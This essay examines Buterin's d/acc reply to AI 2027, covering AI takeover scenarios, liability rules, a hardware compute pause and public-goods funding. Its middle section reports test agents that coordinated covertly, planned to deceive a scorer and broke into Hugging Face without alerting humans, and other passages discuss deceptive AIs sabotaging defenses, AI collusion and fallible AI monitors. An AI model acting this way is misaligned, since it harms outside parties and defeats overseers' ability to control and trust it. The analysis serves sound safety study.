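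Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expected superhuman AI to take longer, but set aside both that dispute and whether such an AI would be dangerous by default. He objected that in *AI 2027*'s story, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. Yet in the same story, scientists have cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest should be able to install air filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

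Against a plague, he guessed that clean air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it eighteenfold, just enough to hold measles to about one new infection per case if the higher estimates of its contagiousness are right. Existing trials of air cleaning support a much smaller reduction. Constant genetic sequencing would also make it hard for a germ to infect the whole world unnoticed.

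On hacking, Buterin repeated his view that developers with good enough AI will find the flaws in their code before attackers do. He also argued from the premise of *AI 2027*, which describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If those copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he wrote, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* describes. This is a good reason to think secure code is possible, but it doesn't show that the copies would write it for us.

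He wanted each person to have an AI on their own device to help them resist persuasion. It would be loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the persuader. He admitted that universal adoption within a few years would be very difficult, but thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

According to *My response to AI 2027*, these defenses can succeed only if local authorities run physical security and are not all controlled by the leading AI. The AI must also be unable to disable their defenses by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin also acknowledges that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

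He hoped that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he didn't claim that people would win such a war. This deterrence depends on what the AI expects to happen if it waits. If it has an 80 percent chance of getting what it wants peacefully, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing, it should attack only if the attack is more than 80 percent likely to succeed. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has much less to lose from a failed attack.

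### What if no leading AI is on our side?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, granted that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But nobody in that story learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody has loyal AI advisers. He also saw no contradiction in the story's medical advances, because he imagined the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors, so that their misaligned AIs make nearly all the new inventions.

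Kokotajlo also thought good defenses would not be enough to win. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to a robot army built by the combined industries of America and China. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, running to 2035, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the loyal advisers and when.

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that finding weaknesses in three particular plans proves little, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better one. He added that AIs would build the defenses in this scenario and that the best AIs would all be allied, so if a defense stood in their way, they could fail to build it or build it badly.

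Kokotajlo and Buterin both reject the idea that the only path forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned, and both think hostility to open source could make matters worse. They disagree about how much to rely on what Buterin calls "armor the sheep" defenses. Kokotajlo points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. He thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones.

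### How fast AI improves, and how far ahead the leader is

Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be too large for defenders to overcome. Whether he is right depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. If some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is:

Leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage with a three-month lead | Advantage with a six-month lead |
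| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Month | 8 times | 64 times |
| Two weeks | About 90 times | About 8,200 times |

No single number measures how powerful an AI is, and an AI with twice the score wouldn't necessarily win a conflict. But the table shows why people who expect slow progress and people who expect explosive progress can disagree about what the same lead means. Buterin's second-strongest AI is a serious defender in the first two rows but probably not in the last.

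Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month delay matters little when physical infrastructure takes years to build. This argument is strong for filters and sensors, and a hostile AI would also need time to build factories and robots. It doesn't apply to hacking or persuasion, which need only software. If progress is very fast, the most dependable defenses are the ones already in place, since they don't require a weaker AI to catch up.

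The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would prepare in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. But slower progress would give people time to learn from early failures, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defense. Buterin wants to slow superintelligence for the same reason, and has proposed a cut in computing power as one way to do it.

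A small gap between companies does not help if the follower's AI is hostile too. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected making an AI safe to set a company back by more than that. The friendly AI would then probably be one of the weaker ones. Davidson concluded, more hopefully, that if weaker AIs can still defend people, it is very valuable for even one company to solve alignment, and governments have a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

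### Would several AIs act independently?

Having many AIs helps only if they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose five companies each have a 50 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five AIs are misaligned is about 3 percent. But suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the companies' training methods share a flaw that makes every AI misaligned, and each company's own mistakes account for the rest of its risk. The chance that all five are misaligned is then about 40 percent, and adding more companies hardly reduces it. Demski expects something like the second case, because companies train their models with similar methods and data.

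Misaligned AIs might still have different goals and fight one another. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thought they would more likely overthrow humanity together and split the resources. Someone else suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might prefer to help people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources, since a deal among the AIs would give it only about a third. Thane Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce that bargain or verify that the AI meant to keep it.

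Davidson thought people had some advantages over AIs as partners in a deal. People can commit themselves through legal institutions, whereas AIs plotting to seize power have reason to doubt one another's promises, and any one of them could expose the rest. Finnveden favored trying to make deals, but he thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of the future, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

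All of this is speculation about AI systems that don't exist yet, but an incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about how current AI agents behave when they discover one another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorized message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

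Many of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag. On July 8 an agent with one of these exercises noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way, and by July 13 they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

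The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without doing the exercise. They could have submitted these flags, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive the scorer. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to read the company's files, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 percent had joined in.

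Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

This is a problem for any defense that relies on copies of one model to watch each other. The refusals show that copies can make different choices, but one agent's refusal did nothing to protect Hugging Face. A shared disposition probably explains part of the agreement, and the message board clearly helped to spread the plan. Developers can limit that spread by properly isolating agents, but isolated copies would still share the same disposition.

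The incident provides much less evidence about AIs from rival companies, because all the agents in the attack came from OpenAI. About 95 percent were copies of one internal model, and the other 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and a common reason to cheat. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of their behavior, but the investigators didn't examine this. The investigators also studied only agents that used the board, so their figures don't show what share of all the agents would have joined.

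Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove nonpublic information from their report. They said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the report gives no sign that they wanted to take over the company. They also cooperated imperfectly, duplicating work, overwriting each other's files and accidentally impersonating one another. Some responded by signing their messages cryptographically, so the group solved some of its coordination problems despite the disorder.

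### Can people check defenses that AI has built?

Kokotajlo imagines a deceptive AI that enthusiastically funds d/acc projects, except the ones that would stop its takeover. He compares this with OpenAI today. Many people don't want the company to hold unaccountable power, but it can neglect reforms to its own governance because there is no consensus that neglecting them proves bad intentions.

Davidson proposed that a company could test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts independently write their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to. Finnveden thought this could have a substantial effect if the whole company took it seriously. Kokotajlo accepted that this would change the situation, but he expected the company's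 leaders to trust their AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

Some defenses are much easier to check than others. Anyone with a particle counter can see whether an air filter works, whoever designed it. A small program can check a mathematical proof about software, though people still have to know what the proof covers. Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to exploit mistakes in the checking program and in people's understanding of the proof. Vaccines need long trials, and an AI adviser is hardest to test, because it could give honest advice for years before misleading its owner at a crucial moment. If people can't trust the most capable AIs, d/acc should rely mostly on defenses that people can test without trusting the builder.

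The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard the checking already is. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

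### Losing control without an attack

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different danger in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people may lose control step by step even if no AI tries to seize it.

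If a government gets 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, it has to listen to workers, because a general strike would threaten most of its budget. If AI does most of the work and that share falls to 10 percent, a strike is only a nuisance. The government could then use its savings to buy automated police, which would make protest less effective too. Each change might look like a sensible way to cut costs.

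Air filters and secure software don't stop AI from replacing human labor, because there is no attack to repel. Spreading AI widely would give more people an income from it and make it harder for one company to dictate terms. But a million small firms that replace their workers with AI reduce the need for human labor as much as one giant firm that replaces the same number of workers. Competition may even speed up the replacement, since a firm that keeps its human workers could lose to one that doesn't.

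The democratic part of d/acc is more useful here than the defensive part. Tools for finding agreement could help people set rules while governments still depend on the public, for example by reserving certain decisions for humans or giving everyone a share of the income from AI. Buterin's plan to join human minds to machines is also meant to keep people useful enough to matter. If it fails, people's influence will depend on whether institutions still honor their votes and property after those institutions no longer need their work.

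## How would the proposed liability rules and compute pause work?

In January 2025, Buterin proposed liability rules and a soft pause on compute in response to critics who thought his defenses would come too late unless someone also slowed the dangerous work. He chose these two measures by asking what regulation he would support if the risk was high and the deadline perhaps five years away.

Buterin chose liability rules and a compute pause partly because ordinary regulation goes out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million, though that figure excluded the cost of earlier research. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophic superintelligence, and governments usually exempt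 their armed forces from safety rules.

### One hacked hospital, four defendants

Suppose a debt-collection firm tells an AI agent to update its records on patients who owe money. The agent breaks into a small hospital's server through an unpatched flaw. From there it reaches a regional network and accidentally shuts down three other emergency rooms, causing $40 million in harm. Buterin considers four parties who might have to pay.

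| Who is liable | What this rewards | Who can pay | Who escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Supervising agents and choosing controllable ones | Large businesses | Anonymous or poor users |
| The deployer, which runs the AI as a service | Monitoring, and blocking dangerous actions | Cloud and AI companies | Nobody is a deployer if users run the model themselves |
| The developer | Safer training and testing | Large laboratories | Volunteers, and developers beyond the court's reach |
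| The owner of equipment the AI takes over | Patching and isolating machines | Banks, large companies | Owners with few assets |

Buterin likes user liability best in principle because the user, here the debt collector, decides what the agent is used for. User liability also favors AI that responds closely to a person over AI that acts alone for long periods. But suppose the firm has only $2 million, and its use of the agent carries a 1 percent chance of this $40 million accident. The expected harm is $400,000, but the firm's own expected loss is only $20,000, so it would refuse to spend $100,000 on supervision that eliminated the risk. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is large enough to sue, so developers would still compete to offer agents that keep customers from being sued. That would help with ordinary business customers but not with an anonymous criminal.

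The deployer could have noticed the agent probing a hospital network and stopped it, and it can afford the damages. But a company that pays for its customers' mistakes has good reason to check their identities, record what they do and refuse service to whole countries. Buterin wants liability close to the user partly to avoid this.

The developer could have trained the agent to stop when it reached a system it had no permission to enter. A court might have trouble tracing the accident to the lack of that training, especially if someone else had retrained the model. Buterin would let people build things they don't control, but he would require those who keep control to use part of it, say 20 percent, for public purposes. Under this principle, a closed laboratory would face stricter rules than a developer who releases open weights, even though nobody can take the weights back.

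The small hospital is the most unusual defendant because it is also a victim. Buterin suggests making it pay for harm that an AI does with its server, which would encourage owners to secure their equipment. This fits d/acc because the incentive works whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI that nobody controls. He expects equipment owners to be well funded more reliably than users are, but many hospitals and water utilities have little money. A large judgment could close the small hospital and leave its town with no emergency room. Owners might also hide break-ins to avoid lawsuits. A fairer rule would excuse an owner who installed available patches promptly, and make the software's manufacturer pay if it had released no patch.

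### When the damage is too large to pay

Insurance could cover much of the hospital case. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a victim's cyber policy typically covers unauthorized access whether a person or a machine is responsible. It may pay for restoring data, lost business and possibly other people's claims. The debt collector is in a worse position because, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, insurers have been able since January 2026 to use a standard exclusion that removes bodily injury caused by generative AI from general business policies.

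According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re offers up to $50 million of specialist cover for errors by AI models, which would be enough for this accident. But insurers think the largest AI companies are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the head of one AI insurer says cover on that scale doesn't exist. A broker quoted in *The coverage gap* thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company. They can't price the risk that a fault in a widely used model will produce thousands of claims at once.

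Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. Victims would be compensated, but developers would have less reason to prevent those losses unless they paid a realistic premium. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts instead add punitive damages to smaller accidents to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Suppose releasing an agent carries a 1 percent chance of the $40 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 million per release. Only one release in a hundred leads to the smaller accident, so the court would add $100 million to the damages each time. Lawsuits would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and nobody knows how to prove a one-in-a-million chance in court.

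Buterin concedes that liability doesn't solve the problem of militaries. Governments can often refuse to let people sue them, and since 1988 American courts have protected some military contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications. If the agent had belonged to an army, the first three defendants might have escaped liability. The small hospital would still have been liable under Buterin's fourth rule. That would be a good incentive to patch its software, but it would be harsh to make the hospital pay for a government's mistake.

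### Liability law in late 2026

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the victim still has to prove causation and that the harm was foreseeable. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI was weaker than its supporters had wanted, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away liability provisions.

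The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a victim must show the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a hacker exploited the flaw. This is close to Buterin's fourth rule, except that the manufacturer pays instead of the owner. The directive exempts free software developed outside a business. Only individuals can claim under it, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital couldn't.

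EU countries have been slow to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive. By June only Hungary had passed the required national law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) raises the open question of who is liable for harm during testing, which is relevant to the Hugging Face attack because it began in a test.

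The closest match in Washington to Buterin's idea is the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October. It covers two of the groups Buterin would hold liable. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers for omitting reasonable safeguards when they had reason to know what their agent could do. Senators have also discussed a broader duty of care for AI companies, but President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

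### The soft pause, step by step

Buterin would turn to the pause only if he became convinced that liability wasn't "muscular" enough. It would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers add a small security chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to laptops or phones.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three valid signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one body must have no military ties.
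3. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies can't authorize one data center without authorizing all of them.
4. If a near-superintelligent AI begins to do things that risk a catastrophe, the bodies stop signing, and the equipped machines shut down within about a week.

Although the signature is all-or-nothing, the pause aims to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent rather than 100 percent. Consumer devices and other hardware without the security chip would keep running and supply the rest.

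Buterin argues that gaining one or two years at the critical moment could be extremely valuable, because a year in "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a century of complacent work. He also thinks that a tenfold or hundredfold cut in computing power could decide a fast struggle between people and a runaway AI. Until then, having the switch would place little burden on developers. The need to go online every week would discourage governments from extending the switch to consumer devices.

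A pause meant to give people time to build defenses would take away most of the computing power they could use to build them, a serious drawback that he doesn't discuss. Defenders find software flaws and design vaccines using the same data centers that would be paused, and the signatures can't exempt them. One alternative would be a signature that lets every machine run for a few hours a day, which would still treat everyone equally.

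The switch also needs several years' notice, because chips already in use don't have it. If the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and every new machine had the security chip from a certain date, older machines would still supply 40 percent of the total after one year and 16 percent after two. It would take about two and a half years for their share to fall to 10 percent, the most that could keep running under a 90 percent cut.

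### Hardware controls that exist or have been proposed

No law requires anything like the weekly signatures. The closest proposal is a bill that Representative Bill Foster planned in 2025. According to Reuters, it would have required regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping them from starting up without a valid export license.

Congress has advanced only the tracking part. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported advanced chips have been diverted to countries such as China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The March version let the department choose among methods including location signals and on-site audits. ZDNet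 Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says that version didn't require a remote off-switch.

The tracking technology seems to work. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia then announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can report where the chips are. Tracking helps inspectors find a chip, but stopping the chip from running requires a lock that its owner can't remove.

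Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would regulate AI companies instead of chips. Introduced in July, it would require developers of the most powerful commercial systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if, for example, an AI sabotaged an instruction to stop, or its unintended actions killed at least ten people. The government would rely on the developer to carry out the order.

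The bill has the weaknesses Buterin saw in earlier regulation. It uses the same $100 million training-cost threshold as SB 1047, and the order comes from one government. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to outsiders. It therefore might not have covered the attack that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

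### Tampering, hidden chips and misuse by the signers

Owners have physical access to the chips and a strong incentive to break the lock. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine Ethereum's currency. Within weeks it accidentally published software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had bypassed it on most of the others. A lock in separate hardware should be harder to defeat, though a government could probably still do it. If altering each chip took a technician two hours, a thousand technicians could alter 100,000 chips in five 40-hour weeks. Random inspections might find the altered chips, since a data center of that size is hard to hide.

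Smaller stocks are easier to hide. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* mentions reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth over $100 million. A pause makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose a government has secret, unlocked chips equal to 2 percent of the world's computing power before the pause. If the pause cut everyone else's computing power by 90 percent, that government would have about a sixth of the computing power still running, or two thirds if the cut were 99 percent.

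The signers also pose a danger, because the hardware needs all three signatures and any one body can stop it by withholding its own. A government that controlled one body could demand concessions in return for its signature, particularly if that government's economy used little AI. However, the same signatures cover all the hardware, so the bodies cannot single out one company or country for a shutdown.

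Accidents could also trigger the switch. If each body had a 0.1 percent chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one unintended shutdown would be about 14 percent a year. Longer-lasting signatures would reduce that risk but delay a deliberate shutdown.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks officials are far more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an emergency with it. Thierer was criticizing the American bill, and Buterin's design makes selective misuse harder. But his doubt about timing also applies to the pause, since three international bodies might argue for weeks about whether the danger was real.

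### How long a cut would last

Researchers keep finding ways to get more from each chip, and these improvements gradually cancel the cut. If the cut leaves a share s of the original computing power, and better algorithms multiply what each chip achieves by g every year, then:

Years until the cut is offset = log(1/s) ÷ log(g)

| Yearly gain from algorithms | 90 percent cut | 99 percent cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
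| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The lower rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. The higher rate represents a case where AI helps speed up research. At 3 times a year, the effect of a 90 percent cut would just about last the two years Buterin wants. At 6 times, AI developers would pass their old level well before the second year ended, so only the deeper cut would last.

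The table probably understates how long the effect of a cut would last, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If the cut slowed progress so that efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, offsetting a 90 percent cut would take 3.3 years instead of 2.1. Some improvements also matter mainly at large scale. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 and attributed most of those they could explain to a change in model design that helps large models far more than small ones. However, a shortage of chips would push more researchers to work on efficiency.

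Ending the pause would also be dangerous. If efficiency tripled each year during a two-year pause, each chip could do nine times as much work by the end. If all the machines restarted in the same week, AI developers would suddenly have nine times their old effective capacity, without the experience they normally gain as capacity grows. Running the machines for only a few hours a day at first would make the increase less sudden.

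### An off-switch in a program against central control

Buterin answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that the switch would limit everyone equally. He contrasts it with export controls, which rely on trusting one side and not the other, and with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race for a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks Aschenbrenner's plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. Under his own scheme, the signers could stop the machines but couldn't take them over, and a government would find it hard to exempt its military because the limit is in the hardware.

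That answer is convincing about who may use AI during a pause, since nobody gains a privileged position unless they cheat, but it is less convincing about who decides to start one. Three bodies would hold a power over the world economy that no institution has now, and ordinary people would have no direct say in its use. The scheme is also practical only while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. Those companies could build unlocked machines for a favored army, so inspectors would have to watch the factories as well as the data centers.

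Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", since ordinary hardware will eventually catch up. But his essay gives no date for ending the signature requirement, and governments might want to keep the power to pause computing for other uses. An expiry date built into the security chips would fit d/acc better, provided the signers couldn't extend it by themselves.

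## Who pays for defensive technology, and by what mechanisms?

A pause would give people time to build defenses, but somebody would still have to pay for them, and ordinary buyers pay too little. Suppose an air filter for a waiting room costs $1,000 a year and saves each of 100 regular visitors $50 in lost work. The filter is worth $5,000 to them together, yet none of them would buy it alone. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) showed that voluntary giving falls further short as more people benefit. In its simplest case, 100 identical people stop donating when one more dollar would still produce $100 of benefit for the group.

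People also have trouble noticing when a defense works. When a program prevents an outbreak, nobody falls ill, so a government can cut the program and hear no complaints for years.

Openness makes the problem worse because most of the usual profit disappears if anyone may copy a product or run a service. A drug company can charge a high price because its patent stops others from copying the drug, and an online service can charge for access. Buterin admits that removing central points of control frustrates many business models. Some projects he funds have built businesses on open designs, but he says the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain–computer interfaces, are proprietary.

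### Quadratic funding and fake donors

Quadratic funding, the remedy in the 2018 paper, uses a sponsor's money to top up small donations. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

| Who donates | Donations | Project's total | Sponsor's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people give $1 each | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
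| One person gives $1 from each of 100 fake accounts | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

In the first row, a donor who adds one more cent raises the project's total funding by about a dollar. Someone who gets only a hundredth of the benefit therefore has a reason to give, as long as the project's total benefit exceeds its cost.

Sponsors can rarely afford the full amount, so Buterin and colleagues also describe a version in which the sponsor pays a fraction α of it. The project then gets α times the quadratic total plus (1 − α) times the donations. If α is 0.1, the 100 real donors raise $1,090.

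The person with 100 fake accounts raises $1,090 too, and if the "project" is her own bank account, she profits by $990. The 2018 paper puts the smallest profitable fraud at 1/α identities, or ten in this case. But that calculation leaves out her donations, most of which the paper's formula returns to her. Once they are included, two identities are enough for a small profit.

Square-root rules for voting have the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes at organizations whose members vote with cryptocurrency tokens. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker who split tokens among many accounts could match the honest voters for $74,900, about 1/4,000 of what it would cost under one vote per token. The estimate assumes that honest voters wouldn't turn out in larger numbers to stop an attack.

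Real people can also cooperate to exploit the formula. Two founders who each give $100 to their own project receive $100 apiece. If both split their $100 evenly between the two projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200. Buterin and colleagues expected large groups of colluders to fall apart, because a member can keep his own contribution and still take a share of the proceeds. In their example, 100 people give $1,000 each and divide $1 million, and a member who secretly gives nothing ends up $801 better off. But *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that Gitcoin, which runs the best-known quadratic rounds, holds them repeatedly. Members can therefore refuse to support a cheat in the next round, which makes collusion more stable.

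Gitcoin now relies on two main defenses. A statistical model uses an account's past transactions to estimate whether it belongs to a real person. Cluster matching then reduces the sponsor's contribution when a project's donors resemble one another, so 100 similar donors count for much less than 100 unrelated ones. Gitcoin's *GG19 Program Round Results* says that cluster matching cut the sponsor's contribution to the most suspicious projects by up to 85 percent. Giveth, a donation platform that ran two quadratic rounds for Gitcoin in late 2025, also looked for fake donors by hand. It found that excluding their donations made no practical difference, which suggests that cluster matching had already discounted most of the fakes Giveth could find.

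This protection reduces matching funds for some honest projects. A participant commenting on Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) noted that ABI Ninja raised $80 from 41 donors and received $5,298 from the matching pool, while SuperUI raised $250 from 79 donors and received $356. Gitcoin's staff explained that the method favors projects whose donors come from varied communities and also support other projects. A new group with its own loyal supporters can therefore look much like a fraud. Gitcoin reports that the organizers of an earlier round noticed this problem and averaged the cluster result with the ordinary quadratic one.

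Some cheating probably still gets through, and even proof of personhood wouldn't stop real people from trading favors. Gitcoin excluded two projects from the GG23 round for rewarding their donors. A commenter also claimed to have traced money from projects to donors and back, and Gitcoin said it was investigating.

### Paying for results

Retroactive funding pays for work that has already proved useful, on the theory that people agree more easily about what helped than about what will help. Optimism, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, has the largest program. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how selected "badgeholders" review projects and vote on how to divide the money. In January 2024, Optimism's third round awarded 30 million of its tokens, then worth around $100 million, to 501 projects.

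The voting rule has changed several times, and each version has had weaknesses. The second round averaged the votes for each project. If an average includes only the people who voted for a project, opponents can lower it by giving the project a tiny allocation. If thirty supporters each allocate 10,000 tokens, the average is 10,000, but ten opponents who each allocate one token cut it to about 7,500. Counting a zero for each voter who skipped the project prevents this. Adding zeros doesn't work well with the median, which later rounds used, because any project supported by fewer than half of the voters would get nothing.

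Buterin thinks expert voters make retroactive funding less of a popularity contest but give an advantage to people who know them personally. Retroactive funding also works better for a security library, which voters can see thousands of developers using, than for a stockpile of masks that prevents an epidemic they never see. Somebody also has to finance the work until the reward arrives.

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to get money to useful projects that few people have heard of. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, and concludes that people are bad at valuing one thing in isolation. Jurors instead compare two projects that contributed to the same result. Suppose a messaging app receives $100,000 and passes 40 percent of it to the two code libraries it uses. If jurors judge the first library three times as important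 as the second, the first gets $30,000 and the second gets $10,000. Each library then passes on part of its share in the same way. Jurors can't compare thousands of projects, so they judge a sample. Competing AI models estimate all the shares, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

The first trial was ambitious for its budget. Gitcoin's *DeepFunding* says that Buterin gave $250,000, of which $170,000 was for open-source projects. According to kronosapiens (2025), a blogger who analyzed the jury's data, the trial aimed to set weights for about 30 projects that Ethereum uses directly and 5,000 dependencies of those projects. Dividing the $170,000 evenly would have given each project about $34.

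A second version covers far fewer projects and has $350,000 to allocate. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that model builders now trade on what expert judges will decide, and profit if they move the market price toward the judges' answers. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (2026) shows that contestants were still submitting weights for 98 projects in May 2026. There is no good evidence yet that the method spends money better than a competent committee would. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that the developer who collected the jurors' answers also built an AI model to help them vote. This saves jurors time, but if an AI suggests their answers, they become a weaker check on the competing AI models.

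### Prizes and promises to buy

A prize sponsor describes a result and pays whoever achieves it. DARPA awarded $29.5 million through its AI contest for repairing software flaws, but only $8.5 million went to the winners of the final. The rest supported teams along the way, because small companies can't easily finance two years of research for a chance of winning.

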